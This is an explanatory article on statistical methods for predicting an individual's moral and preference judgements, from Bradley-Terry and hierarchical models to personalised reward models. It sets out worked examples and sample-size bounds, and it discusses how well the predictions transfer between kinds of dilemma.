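# Predicting one person's moral and other value judgements on new cases, and how well the predictions transfer between kinds of dilemma

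## The task of predicting one person's judgements on new cases

Predicting a person's value judgements means using their answers to a limited set of questions to work out how they would answer others. Each question is a *case*, usually a choice between two options, such as which of two patients should get the only available kidney or whether a driverless car with failed brakes should swerve. A *preference model* is a function that a researcher fits to the person's answers and uses to predict their answers to other cases. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach in work on driverless cars, food donation, antimicrobial drugs and kidney exchange. The steps are nearly the same in each area. Researchers show people hypothetical cases, record their choices and train a model to reproduce the preferences behind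 them. The same methods apply to judgements with no moral content, such as which film to watch.

The problem matters for AI because a system that acts on someone's behalf will meet cases that person has never judged. If it cannot ask each time, how well its choices match the person's judgements will depend on how accurately it predicts them.

### Three degrees of newness

A new case can differ from the old ones a little or a lot. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) describes a kidney survey in which the imaginary patients varied in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and general health (no other major problem, or skin cancer). Three features with two values each give eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs, and every participant judged all 28. A *dilemma family* is a set of cases like these, which share one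 setting and vary in the same features.

If a participant had stopped after 20 pairs, the other eight would be the least novel kind of new case. The participant would already have seen both ages, both drinking habits and both states of health, so only the combinations would be new.

A new case can also keep the setting but add a feature or change the wording. For example, *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) uses two sets of kidney transplant cases. Patients in the first set differ in their number of dependents, the life-years a transplant would add, drinks per day and crimes committed. Patients in the second set differ in elderly dependents, life-years, years on the waiting list, weekly working hours after the operation and obesity. Only life-years appear in both sets in the same form. Strictly, a new feature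 makes a slightly different family, but it is reasonable to treat this as a change within one family because the question and the setting stay the same.

In the third degree, the new case comes from a different family. For example, the person has answered questions about kidneys, and the new case concerns a lifeboat or a lie to a friend. *Generalisation within a family* means predicting correctly when only the combinations, the features or the wording are new. *Transfer across families* means predicting correctly in a family where the model has none of this person's answers.

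### The basic model

Most of this work starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Every option has a score, and the scores of two options fix the probability that a person picks one over the other. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) describes a plain version for kidney patients, with one score per patient profile and a single set of scores for all respondents together. Scores of that kind are no help with a patient who never appeared in the survey. To predict new cases, researchers build the score out of features, as Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, did for driverless-car dilemmas. The score, or utility, of option x is a weighted sum:

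u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the option's features. Each *weight* w is a number for how strongly a feature counts for or against an option. The probability of choosing A over B is the logistic function of the difference in utility:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Equal utilities give a probability of one half, and a large difference pushes it towards 0 or 1.

A person might give a weight of 0.2 to each life-year gained and 0.5 to each dependent child. Patient A would gain 10 years and has no children, so u(A) = 0.2 × 10 = 2.0. Patient B would gain 4 years and has two children, so u(B) = 0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.8. The difference is 0.2, so the model predicts a probability of about 0.55 that the person favours A. If B had three children, the difference would be −0.3 and the probability would fall to about 0.43.

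The ratio of the weights is an exchange rate, and for this person one child offsets two and a half life-years. The overall size of the weights shows how consistently the person follows that rate. If both weights are multiplied by ten, the exchange rate stays the same, but the difference between A and B grows to 2 and the probability of A rises to about 0.88.

Fitting reverses this calculation, finding the weights from the person's choices. For any trial set of weights, the researcher computes the probability of each choice the person made, takes its negative logarithm and adds up the results over all the answered cases. The best weights are those with the smallest total. In the example, a choice of A adds about 0.60 to the total and a choice of B about 0.80, so a choice of B has more influence on the weights. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, add a penalty on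 large weights, as is common. Without one, if a weighted sum matched all of a person's answers perfectly, the fitted weights would grow without limit, because larger weights would always bring the predicted probabilities closer to certainty.

The penalty also helps with a worse difficulty, which is that the answers often do not settle the weights. If the patient with more life-years also has more children in every case, no number of answers can show which feature did the work. Wojtowicz and colleagues faced an extreme version. They turned the text of each moral dilemma into 4,096 numbers with a language model, while each participant made only 20 choices. Their remedy was to reduce the 4,096 numbers to ten nameable dimensions, such as privacy and adherence to tradition, and this predicted left-out choices 8.1 percentage points better than ten random dimensions did. (Another remedy is to borrow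 from other people's answers.)

Well-chosen cases also help. In the kidney experiments of *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020), one patient always had the longer life expectancy and the other had more dependents, so every answer showed which feature the participant put first. The experimenters then described each participant by a single number, the share of choices that went to the patient with the longer life expectancy. This number is a clean measure of priority but a very crude preference model, because it gives the same odds whether the gap in life expectancy is one year or twenty.

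A weighted sum is a simplification. Of the 20 people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidney allocation, ten used cut-offs or other nonlinear scales for a feature. Some people treat dependents as a yes-or-no matter, so four children count the same as one, whereas the weights above would put the two patients 1.5 units apart. For one participant in the data of Cousins and colleagues, going from no dependents to one mattered far more than going from one to two, and life-years counted only when a patient had no dependents. A model that allowed such rules predicted 78% of this participant's choices, against 76% for the weighted sum. Averaged over participants, the two models were about equally accurate, at close to 90%, so the weighted sum seems to lose little accuracy as long as the test cases resemble the fitted ones.

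### The same weights in a lifeboat

The next case for the example model comes from another family of dilemmas. A lifeboat has room for one more, and two people are in the water. Each has one child and can expect to live another 30 years. The person at the helm promised to come back for one of them and made no promise to the other.

The weights for life-years and children can at least be applied arithmetically to the new case. They contribute 6.5 to each side and cancel, so the model returns a probability of 0.5. The promise is central to the case but has no weight, because no kidney patient in the fitted cases had been promised anything. If the second swimmer could expect 35 years instead, the utility difference would be 1.0 in her favour, and the model would predict her rescue with a probability of 0.73. A person who values keeping a promise at more than 1.0, the equivalent of two children,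 would rescue the other swimmer. The kidney answers don't show whether the person being predicted values it that much.

Applying even the two weights that carry over assumes that the person trades life-years against children at sea as they do in a transplant clinic. Someone might think it proper for a hospital to count life-years but monstrous for a helmsman to do so.

Describing cases in more general terms partly closes the gap between kinds of dilemma. Kim and colleagues mapped the characters in their car dilemmas onto abstract features such as "old" or "doctor", which could appear in any setting, and proposed testing the model on other kinds of dilemma in a later experiment. A language model is more general still, because it can turn any text into numbers, including text about a promise. But the weight on the promise must still be learned from the person's answers, and with the usual kind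 of penalty on weights, it stays at zero if none of the answered cases bears on it. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test whether the dimensions they found for one domain also work in another.

### Measuring success

The basic measure is *held-out accuracy*, the share of a person's answers predicted correctly among those not used to fit the model. Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person on 70% of the answers, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this with 20 different splits. Kim and colleagues fitted on the first eight of each respondent's 13 cases and tested on the last five, so one person's accuracy can only be a multiple of 20% and means little until averaged with many others. Wojtowicz and colleagues predicted each of the 20 choices from the other 19. All three designs draw the test cases from the same family as the fitted ones, so they test generalisation within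 a family. No model can be expected to reach 100%, since people do not always repeat their own answers.

High accuracy may have little to do with how well a model predicts what is particular to an individual. Suppose 100 people each answer ten cases, and in each case 80 of them give the majority answer. A predictor that always names the majority answer gets 800 of the 1,000 answers right. This 80% is the *population baseline*, the accuracy available from predicting the same answer for everyone. If a personal model also scores 80%, its score is no evidence that it has learned anything about the individuals. A model that scores 84% has gained four of the 20 percentage points available above the baseline.

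A personal model can capture something about individuals even when it is no more accurate overall than the majority predictor. In each of those cases, 80 people conform and 20 dissent. The majority predictor is right about all 80 conformers and none of the dissenters. A personal model might also reach 80% by being right about 70 conformers and 10 of the 20 dissenters. It is therefore useful to examine the dissenting answers separately.

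*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot answers and chose the first, the second or neither. The proportions were close to those in the example. The majority of three annotators matched the individual's own label about 80% of the time on harmlessness and 77% on helpfulness, although these figures are inflated because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority. A language model given examples of one annotator's past judgements was right only 49% and 53% of the time overall. On labels that differed from the majority, where predicting the majority label is always wrong, the model was right 37% and 36% of the time. Random guessing among three labels would be right 33% of the time, so this is weaker evidence of individual signal than He and colleagues suggest. There was better evidence when they compared predictions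 based on the annotator's own past judgements with predictions based on someone else's. Using the annotator's own judgements scored 2.8 points higher on harmlessness and 4.4 points higher on helpfulness.

A fair baseline leaves out the person's own answers. In *CIDER* (2026), a dataset on what personal information people are willing to disclose, the group baseline for each user is the average answer of the other users. A second baseline is a fixed rule of never sharing.

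*Correlation across people* measures, for one case at a time, whether the predictions vary from person to person as the real answers do. In the 80–20 example, the majority predictor makes the same prediction for everybody, so it has no correlation, while the personal model with the same accuracy has a correlation of about 0.38.

On rating scales too, two sets of predictions can be equally accurate but correlate differently with the real ratings. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, give the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Predicting 3 for both is off by one point each time, and so is predicting 3 and 5, but only the second pair of predictions puts the two people in the right order. Their study used *digital twins*, which are language models given a record of one person and asked to answer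 as that person would. They scored accuracy as one minus the average error divided by the length of the scale, so predictions close to the real rating get partial credit.

| What the language model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
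| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Measured by accuracy alone, 500 answers seem to offer almost no advantage over a few demographic facts. The correlations show that the answers did add some information about how people differ, though not much. A system that acts for somebody needs to get the answer itself right, so a good correlation is not enough if the system's accuracy doesn't beat the population baseline.

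A second kind of correlation, easily confused with this one, is measured across questions within a single person. It can be high even when the prediction uses no information about that person, because some questions get high answers from nearly everyone. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) predicted everyone's ratings of facial attractiveness from the population average and got a correlation of 0.590 across faces. Using 20 of the person's own ratings raised it only to 0.622. For artworks, the average gave 0.436, and 100 personal ratings raised this to 0.554. A personal model could improve more on the average for artworks because 28% of raters had the opposite preference from the population on the main axis, abstract versus figurative art.

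## How models combine one person's answers with everyone else's

### Eight answers and eighteen weights

Kim and colleagues fitted their driverless-car model, which has 18 features, to eight answers per person. That is too few to determine the weight a person puts on each feature. For example, suppose that in a kidney case patient A would gain five more life-years than patient B, and B has one more child than A. The prediction depends on five times the weight on a life-year minus the weight on a child. This equals 0.5 if the two weights are 0.2 and 0.5, 0.3 and 1.0, or 0.1 and 0, although the last pair ignores children entirely. All three pairs give the same prediction, so a person's answer to this case cannot show which pair is right.

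Each further case adds one more sum, so eight cases give eight sums. That leaves at least ten independent ways to change the 18 weights without changing any prediction about the fitted cases. The person also reveals only which option they picked, not the sums, and eight two-way choices have only 256 possible patterns.

If a person's answers don't test a feature, as with the promise in the lifeboat, the usual penalty on large weights leaves that feature's weight at zero, even if nearly everyone else gives it a positive weight. Other people's answers provide a better default for the missing weight.

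### The group average as a starting point

A *hierarchical Bayesian model* treats each person's weights as a random draw from a group distribution. Kim and colleagues used a normal distribution:

wᵢ ~ Normal(m, Σ)

Here wᵢ is the list of person i's weights, and m is the list of group averages. The covariance matrix Σ describes how widely people differ on each weight and which weights tend to rise and fall together. Kim and colleagues estimated all of these at once, so each person's answers affected the estimates of m and Σ, which in turn affected the estimates of each person's weights. For a new person, researchers can hold m and Σ fixed and estimate only that person's weights.

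Take the weight on a dependent child. Suppose it averages 0.5 across the group, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The new person's own answers point to 1.1, but there are so few of them that the standard error is 0.6. The combined estimate is an average of 0.5 and 1.1 in which each figure counts in proportion to its precision, meaning one divided by the square of its spread:

(0.5/0.3² + 1.1/0.6²) / (1/0.3² + 1/0.6²) = (5.56 + 3.06) / (11.11 + 2.78) = 0.62

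The group average has four fifths of the weight in this estimate, and the person's own answers have one fifth. Statisticians call the pull towards the group average *shrinkage*. It weakens as the person gives more answers, because the standard error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. If the person's answers alone still gave an estimate of 1.1, four times as many would halve the standard error and bring the combined estimate to 0.80. Sixteen times as many would bring it to 0.98. The formula is an approximation when each answer is a choice between two options.

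If the group figures are correct, shrinkage is right on average. People whose own answers give an estimate of 1.1 with this much error have true weights averaging 0.62, because most of their estimates are high partly by chance. But about 2% of the group have a true weight of 1.1 or more, and the model underestimates it until they have answered many more questions. Suppose someone with a true weight of 1.1 must choose between a patient with one more child and a patient who would gain four more life-years, worth 0.2 each. The true weights favour the first patient by 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3. With the shrunken weight of 0.62, the model favours the second by 0.18 and predicts the wrong choice.

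The covariance lets an answer about one feature change the estimated weight on another. Kim and colleagues give the example of infancy and pregnancy, where a culture that values one highly should also value the other highly. Suppose both weights have a standard deviation of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.8 across people. If the person's answers move the estimate for infants 0.12 above the group average, as in the example above, the estimate for pregnant women rises by 0.8 × 0.12, or about 0.10, even if none of the person's cases included a pregnant woman.

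In principle, the same arithmetic could use a person's answers about kidneys to help predict their answers about lifeboats. A kidney answer would shift the estimated weight on keeping a promise if, across people, that weight were correlated with a weight the kidney answer informs. But researchers can learn such a correlation from data only if enough other people have answered both kinds of case, and Kim and colleagues had only car dilemmas. Estimating correlations takes a lot of data even within one kind of dilemma. Eighteen features have 18 variances and 153 covariances, and for one illustration Kim and colleagues estimated them from 1,287 answers by 99 Danish respondents, using a prior that mildly favours weak correlations.

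A model like this will misjudge anybody who breaks the usual pattern, such as a person who cares a great deal about infants and not at all about pregnancy. It also does badly when a group is split into opposed camps. A normal distribution has a single peak, so if half the group has a weight of −1 and the other half +1, the fitted average is zero, a weight that nobody holds. The opposed tastes in art that Higashi found suggest that such splits do occur. Still, linking people's answers is clearly useful. When Kim and colleagues removed the group level and fitted each respondent separately, adding respondents no longer improved accuracy.

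### Shared scoring functions

Kim and colleagues could list their features because the dilemmas used a fixed cast of characters, but free text comes with no such list. Chatbot developers have this problem when they train a *reward model*, which scores a language model's replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. People choose between two replies to the same prompt, and the developers use the Bradley-Terry formula to fit one scoring function to everybody's choices. A personalised reward model scores replies by how much one particular person is likely to prefer them.

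A *factorised* reward model builds the personal score out of a few scoring functions that everybody shares:

r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + wₖφₖ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt and y the reply. The functions φ are the same for everyone, and each person has their own mixing weights w. This is the weighted sum of the basic model, except that a computer learns the features from data. A table of how strongly each of 1,000 people prefers one reply to the other in each of 1,000 pairs has a million cells. With six shared functions, six numbers per person and six per pair, 12,000 in all, are enough to generate the whole table. Adding a new person requires only six more numbers.

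Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, learn the functions in two steps. They first apply singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table by the product of two thin ones, to a table of who preferred what. This gives rough starting values for the functions and for everyone's weights. They then adjust both together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each prediction depends on the product of two unknowns, so the fit has many local optima, and it needs the starting values because different runs can otherwise reach different solutions. The product also has no natural scale, since doubling every function and halving every weight changes no prediction. A penalty on the weights fixes the scale.

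For a new person, the functions stay fixed and only the weights are fitted, using ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution. To choose each question, Shenfeld and colleagues work out which weights are still plausible given the answers so far, then present the pair of replies for which those weights give the most different predictions. In their tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

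*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula. An existing reward model turns each prompt and reply into 4,096 numbers, and each shared function is a weighted sum of those numbers. *LoRe* fits the shared functions and the training users' mixing weights together, then keeps the functions fixed and fits only the mixing weights for each new person.

The main difference is that LoRe's mixing weights can't be negative and must add up to one. If someone dislikes what a shared function rewards, the model of Shenfeld and colleagues can give that function a negative weight, but LoRe can represent that person only if another function rewards the opposite quality. Because the weights sum to one, LoRe also predicts the same probabilities for two people with the same priorities, even if one follows them every time and the other is erratic. The basic model captures that difference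 through the overall size of the weights.

A model with more shared functions can make finer distinctions between people, but each function adds a weight to estimate for every new person, so the model needs more of that person's answers. With 40 answers per person, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six functions.

Factorised models assume that people differ only in how much weight they give to a small set of shared concerns, so their predictions depend on whose answers were used to learn that set. Shenfeld and colleagues needed many people to judge the same pairs of replies, which few datasets offer, so they relied largely on language models playing human users. For one dataset they created 84 simulated users, each with two traits drawn from seven attributes such as length. When they asked GPT-4 to name the main dimensions the model had learned, it gave labels such as "Informal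 vs. Formal", which were close to the original attributes. This suggests that the fitting method works, but also that the model may have no dimension for what a real person cares about most if it is not among the seven attributes.

### Distributions in place of single weights

The factorised models could learn more from other people's answers, because they share the scoring functions but not information about which mixtures of those functions are common. Shenfeld and colleagues' penalty pulls a new person's weights towards zero, where the model gives both replies in any pair an equal chance of being preferred, whereas a hierarchical model would pull them towards the group average. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of both models, and adds that a single set of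 weights doesn't show how reliable it is. The second point is a little unfair to Shenfeld and colleagues, who calculate the uncertainty in the weights but use it only to choose questions.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that infers a whole distribution for each person. The paper considers a population in which some users want detailed replies and others want short ones. A single reward model averages the two groups' preferences and scores both kinds of reply equally, which suits neither group. The method instead uses two neural networks. The first, the encoder, takes a batch of one person's choices and produces a probability distribution over a few hidden numbers, z, that represent how this person's preferences differ from other people's. The second takes a prompt,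 a reply and a value of z, and produces a score for the reply.

The ideal way to train these networks would be to maximise the probability of everyone's choices, averaged over every possible z. That sum is too large to compute, so Poddar and colleagues maximise a lower bound on it:

average of log P(choices given z) − distance between the person's distribution and a common prior

The average is over values of z drawn from the encoder's distribution for that person. The first term is higher for values of z that better explain the person's choices. The second term keeps each person's distribution close to a common starting distribution unless their choices justify moving it, which is a form of shrinkage. A new person requires no fitting, because passing their choices through the encoder once gives their distribution. The spread of that distribution also shows which further questions would be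 most informative.

Because z feeds a flexible network, the method can represent opposed camps that a single normal distribution over weights would blur together. It assumes that an encoder trained on earlier users can interpret a new user's choices. When each person has given few answers, training can also fail through what statisticians call posterior collapse. The easiest way to reduce the distance term is to give everyone the common prior, and the encoder learns to do this if a handful of choices improves the predictions too little to outweigh that term. The model then predicts from the population as a whole rather than from the person's own answers. Lee and colleagues cite this as a known failing of the method.

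Their own method, variational reward factorisation, adds distributions to the factorised model. An encoder turns each of a person's choices into a normal distribution, whose mean estimates the person's position in a space of preferences and whose spread shows how uncertain that estimate is. The method then averages the estimates, weighting them by precision with the same arithmetic that gave 0.62 above, so uncertain estimates have little influence. Each shared scoring function has a region in the same space. The closer the person's distribution is to a function's region, in both position and spread, the larger that function's mixing weight. As in LoRe, the weights are positive and sum to one.

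Lee and colleagues also move predictions towards 0.5 when the shared functions disagree. If the weighted average of the functions favours one reply by 1.0 and they all agree, the predicted probability is 0.73. If their scores have a variance of 4 around the same average, the formula divides the 1.0 by 1.6 and the probability drops to 0.65. This makes the predictions less overconfident, but the variance depends only on the mixing weights and the scores. Someone firmly committed to two conflicting concerns therefore gets the same adjustment as someone whose few answers don't show which of the two matters to them.

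The prior in this method is a blend of the regions that belong to the shared functions, so it pulls the estimate of each person's preferences towards those the model has already learned. Replacing it with a standard normal distribution lowered accuracy on all three datasets Lee and colleagues used. The pull evidently helps for most people, but it also applies to a person unlike anyone in the training data.

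### A trained starting point

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, keep the factorised formula, with just two shared functions, and change how the fit for a new person begins. Their method is a form of *meta-learning*, which trains a model to adapt well. It rehearses the arrival of a new person over and over:

1. Take a person from the training set and give them the common starting weights.
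2. Move the weights one step in the direction that best improves the fit to a tenth of that person's answers.
3. Measure the error on the other nine tenths.
4. Adjust the starting weights and the shared functions so that the error after the step would have been smaller.

For a new person, the model then begins with the starting weights and updates them in one or a few steps using that person's answers. Since a single step can't change the weights much, the starting point works much like the group average in a hierarchical model, and the method assumes that each person's weights are close to it.

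Cai and colleagues knew that predictions would be less accurate for people far from the starting point, so they changed the training to give those people more influence. In each batch of users, they set a threshold at the median error and multiplied each person's error by a factor that rises smoothly with the error. The factor is 0.73 for an error 0.5 above the threshold and 0.27 for an error 0.5 below it.

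Reweighting helped only slightly with the people it was meant to help. On PRISM, a dataset of real people's preferences between chatbot replies, accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of new users was 37.9% with reweighting and 37.2% without it, where chance is 50%. Part of the shortfall below chance is noise, because users had about six conversations each, half of them reserved for testing, and picking out the lowest scores selects for bad luck as well as for unusual values. Still, there is little sign that reweighting solves the problem of predicting people with unusual values.

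### Adding replies that nobody has judged

Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, supplement the few choices each person has made with a large pool of replies, which a language model can write by the thousand. This is *semi-supervised* learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled examples. They first fit a factorised model to the labelled comparisons. They then use it to predict which replies in the pool each person would like or dislike, keep the confident predictions, and retrain on those predictions and the real choices together. They repeat this cycle several times, restarting the model from scratch each time.

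Comparisons determine only the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt. Suppose the preferred and rejected replies score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but the reply rejected on the first prompt scores far above the one preferred on the second, so no single cut-off can separate liked replies from disliked ones. Xu and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pushes the average score of each pair towards zero, which would turn both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5. They then use each person's labelled choices to estimate the probability that the person prefers a reply with a given score. Using the unjudged replies made predictions for users in the training set 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points worse without the penalty, and 0.5 to 1.8 points better with it.

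The method assumes that the model's confident guesses about a person are mostly correct. The added labels contain no new facts about the person, because the model infers them all from choices the person already made. If those choices gave a false impression, retraining can reinforce it. For a new person, Xu and colleagues still need some real comparisons, and they freeze the shared functions as Bose and colleagues do.

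### A person outside the shared functions

Suppose researchers have learned two shared functions from kidney cases, one that rewards life-years and one that rewards dependent children. A new person cares only about time on the waiting list, which nobody in the sample cared about, and always picks the patient who has waited longer.

The fit for this person can change only the two mixing weights. If waiting time is unrelated to life-years and children in the cases, no mixture of the two functions predicts the choices better than a coin toss, and the best weights are zero. The fitted weights may differ from zero by chance after ten answers and will be very close to zero after a thousand, but the model will still be right only half the time. A model like LoRe couldn't set both weights to zero, since they must sum to one, so it would keep making definite predictions based on life-years and children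 for a person who considers neither.

The outcome can be worse if waiting time is correlated with one of the other features. Suppose that in 70% of cases the patient who has waited longer would also gain fewer life-years. A factorised model that allows negative weights will then infer that this person prefers patients who gain less, and it will be right on about 70% of held-out cases of the same kind, which looks like partial success. On new cases where the longer wait goes with the smaller gain only 30% of the time, it will be right about 30% of the time. More answers to the original cases would only have made the estimate of the false weight more precise.

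Most people will be less extreme, with preferences that lie partly inside the shared functions and partly outside:

true score = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + remainder

More answers reduce the error in w₁ and w₂. They do nothing about the remainder, because the model has no weight that could represent it. This is a different problem from shrinkage, which a person can overcome by answering more, as the estimate that rose from 0.62 to 0.98 did. A hierarchical model with waiting time on its list of features would in time find this person's weight on it. (If the list left out waiting time, that model would be stuck as well.)

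The uncertainty estimates in these models also don't reliably identify a person whose preferences don't fit those the model learned from other people. In the formula of Lee and colleagues, the spread around a person's position shrinks with every answer, whether or not the answers agree with one another. Like the confidence region of Shenfeld and colleagues, this spread measures uncertainty about where the person sits among the learned preferences, not whether the person fits among them at all. Held-out accuracy that stays low as answers accumulate is a better warning sign.

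Retraining the shared functions with this person included may not help much either. When fitting them, Bose and colleagues average the error within each person before summing over people. In their PRISM fit, which had 643 training users, this person would contribute one part in 643 to the total, whether they had given ten answers or ten thousand. A function for waiting time is therefore worthwhile only if enough other people care about it too. The alternative is to give this person a separate weight on waiting time, but someone must first notice that the model leaves it out. If nobody can identify the missing feature, searching for it again means fitting many weights to few answers.

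## How much data theory requires, and what limits transfer

A model that uses other people's answers to predict one person's judgements needs answers from many people to learn what they share, such as the scoring functions of a factorised model. It also needs answers from each new person to fit that person's own weights. However many answers it has, the model can still make wrong predictions in a different family of dilemmas.

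### How many people it takes to learn what is shared

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, analyse a factorised reward model much like that of Shenfeld and colleagues. Developers pick the model with the lowest average error on the answers they have collected. What they want is a low average error over the whole population, including people who never took part. Barreto and colleagues prove a limit on the gap between these two averages. If m raters each give n answers, then with probability 1 − δ the gap for a given model is at most

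(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

W is the variance of the model's error across a single rater's answers, averaged over raters. B is the variance of the model's average error across raters, so it is large if the model predicts some people much better than others. More answers per rater shrink W/n but don't change B. More raters reduce the effect of both.

Suppose a model is wrong about 28% of the time, and people's individual error rates have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. B is then about 0.02 and W about 0.18. With δ at 5%, the formula gives these limits:

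| Raters | Answers from each | Limit on the gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 17.3 |
| 20 | unlimited | 16.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.0 |

With 20 raters, unlimited answers from each are barely better than 50 from each, because 20 people are still a small sample of the population. Among the three rows with 1,000 answers in total, the limit is lowest when every answer comes from a different rater. The real gap will usually be smaller than these upper limits.

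The proof assumes that developers draw raters at random from the people the model will serve, and draw each rater's cases at random. Paid annotators are rarely a random sample of users, and hiring more of them doesn't fix that. The formula also assumes that the model is fixed in advance. If developers instead choose the model that best fits the data, the limit rises with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable models they choose from. Personalisation increases that number, so if everybody agrees, a personalised model may need more data without predicting any better.

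The advice to collect one answer per rater doesn't work for a personal model, because one answer can't both fit a person's weights and test them. Barreto and colleagues cover new users by treating the fitting of weights as part of the model, so each rater must give answers for fitting in addition to the n that count in the formula. If fitting takes 30 answers, every extra rater must give 30 before the first one that counts. With the variances above and a large fixed total of answers, the limit is lowest at about 16 counted answers per rater, or 46 in all. That still favours many raters over a few who give hundreds of answers each.

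Barreto and colleagues ran their main experiments on simulated people. They took about 61,000 pairs of chatbot replies from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and measured 13 properties of each reply, such as its length and its share of adverbs. Each simulated person liked or disliked each property with equal strength, and always chose the reply with the higher total score across the properties. The model had to learn its own scoring functions from these choices, without being given the 13 properties. The researchers then tested it on 500 simulated people who were not among the original raters.

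Barreto and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they increased the number of raters from 20 to 100. But they also lengthened the training to keep the number of answers per rater roughly constant, so the total number of answers grew fivefold and the experiment doesn't test the claim about a fixed total. In another run, they drew the raters from a population whose mix of likes and dislikes differed from that of the test users. This lowered accuracy, but much less than it did for a single model used for everyone.

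Barreto and colleagues also ran a test somewhat closer to real people, using published reward models, each trained on human choices, in place of people. There were eight reward models on UltraFeedback and ten on a second dataset. They trained on the choices of all but one reward model, then used 50 choices from the remaining one to predict its other choices. The personalised model matched or beat the single shared model in most cases. However, the test included only pairs of replies on which at least three reward models differed from the majority, so the advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

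### How many answers a new person must give

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, consider a person whose choices follow a weighted sum of d known features. They distinguish predicting the person's choices from recovering the weights.

For prediction, if the person never makes a mistake, the number of answers required grows no faster than

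(1/ε) × (d + ln(1/δ))

Here ε is the share of wrong predictions the researcher will tolerate, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the number of questions needed, and so does halving the tolerated error. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it shows how the number of questions grows but not what that number is. It also assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the answered ones.

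Mistakes in a person's answers make the task harder, because in the Bradley-Terry model a choice between two nearly equal options is close to a coin toss. If a researcher asks only about such near-ties, the number of answers required can grow exponentially as the tolerated error ε shrinks. Ge and colleagues show that when the differences between options are reasonably spread out, the number grows much more slowly, as a power of 1/ε.

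Recovering the weights can be impossible even when the person makes no mistakes. If one patient in every pair is better on every feature, and no weight is negative, every possible set of weights favours that patient. A model could predict all such choices perfectly without showing how the person trades one feature against another.

A little inconsistency in people's answers makes it easier to estimate the weights they give to each feature. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the patient with the higher utility more often when the difference in utility is larger, so the weights can be estimated from how often they do so. If each feature also varies enough across the cases, separately from the others, the error in the estimated weights shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of answers.

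The simulated people of Barreto and colleagues show what such growth can look like in practice. With 60 raters and 32 learned scoring functions, accuracy on new users rose as follows:

| Answers from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A single model for everyone scored 62.6%, better than a personal model fitted to five answers. The gain after 30 answers is small, and the figure for 30 is uncertain by about eight points either way. These users never made mistakes, so if the learned functions had fully captured their preferences, tripling the number of answers should have removed up to two thirds of the error, but the error fell only from 23% to 21%. The remaining error probably comes from imperfect scoring functions or the short fitting run.

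The scoring functions were still essential. When Barreto and colleagues learned the features without distinguishing between raters and then fitted personal weights to ten answers, accuracy was 62.9%, about the same as without personalisation. Two language models given ten of the user's choices as examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance. Both models date from 2024, and the likes and dislikes in this experiment were unusual, such as a taste for alliteration.

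### Choosing the questions

A researcher who can choose the questions needs far fewer of them. Suppose only life-years and children matter, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two weights are positive and add up to one. The researcher first asks about a pair of patients who would tie if the weight on life-years were 0.5. If the person picks the patient with more life-years, the weight must be above 0.5, and the next pair would tie at 0.75. Each answer halves the range of possible weights, so after five questions the range is 1/32 of its original width.

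Ge and colleagues extend this search to d features by repeating it in d − 1 directions. The number of questions grows in proportion to d × ln(√d/ε), where ε is now the distance between the estimated and true lists of weights. Their method takes about 12 questions to get within 0.1 of the true weights with four features, and about 85 with 18. Getting within 0.05 takes one more question per direction, or 15 and 102 in total.

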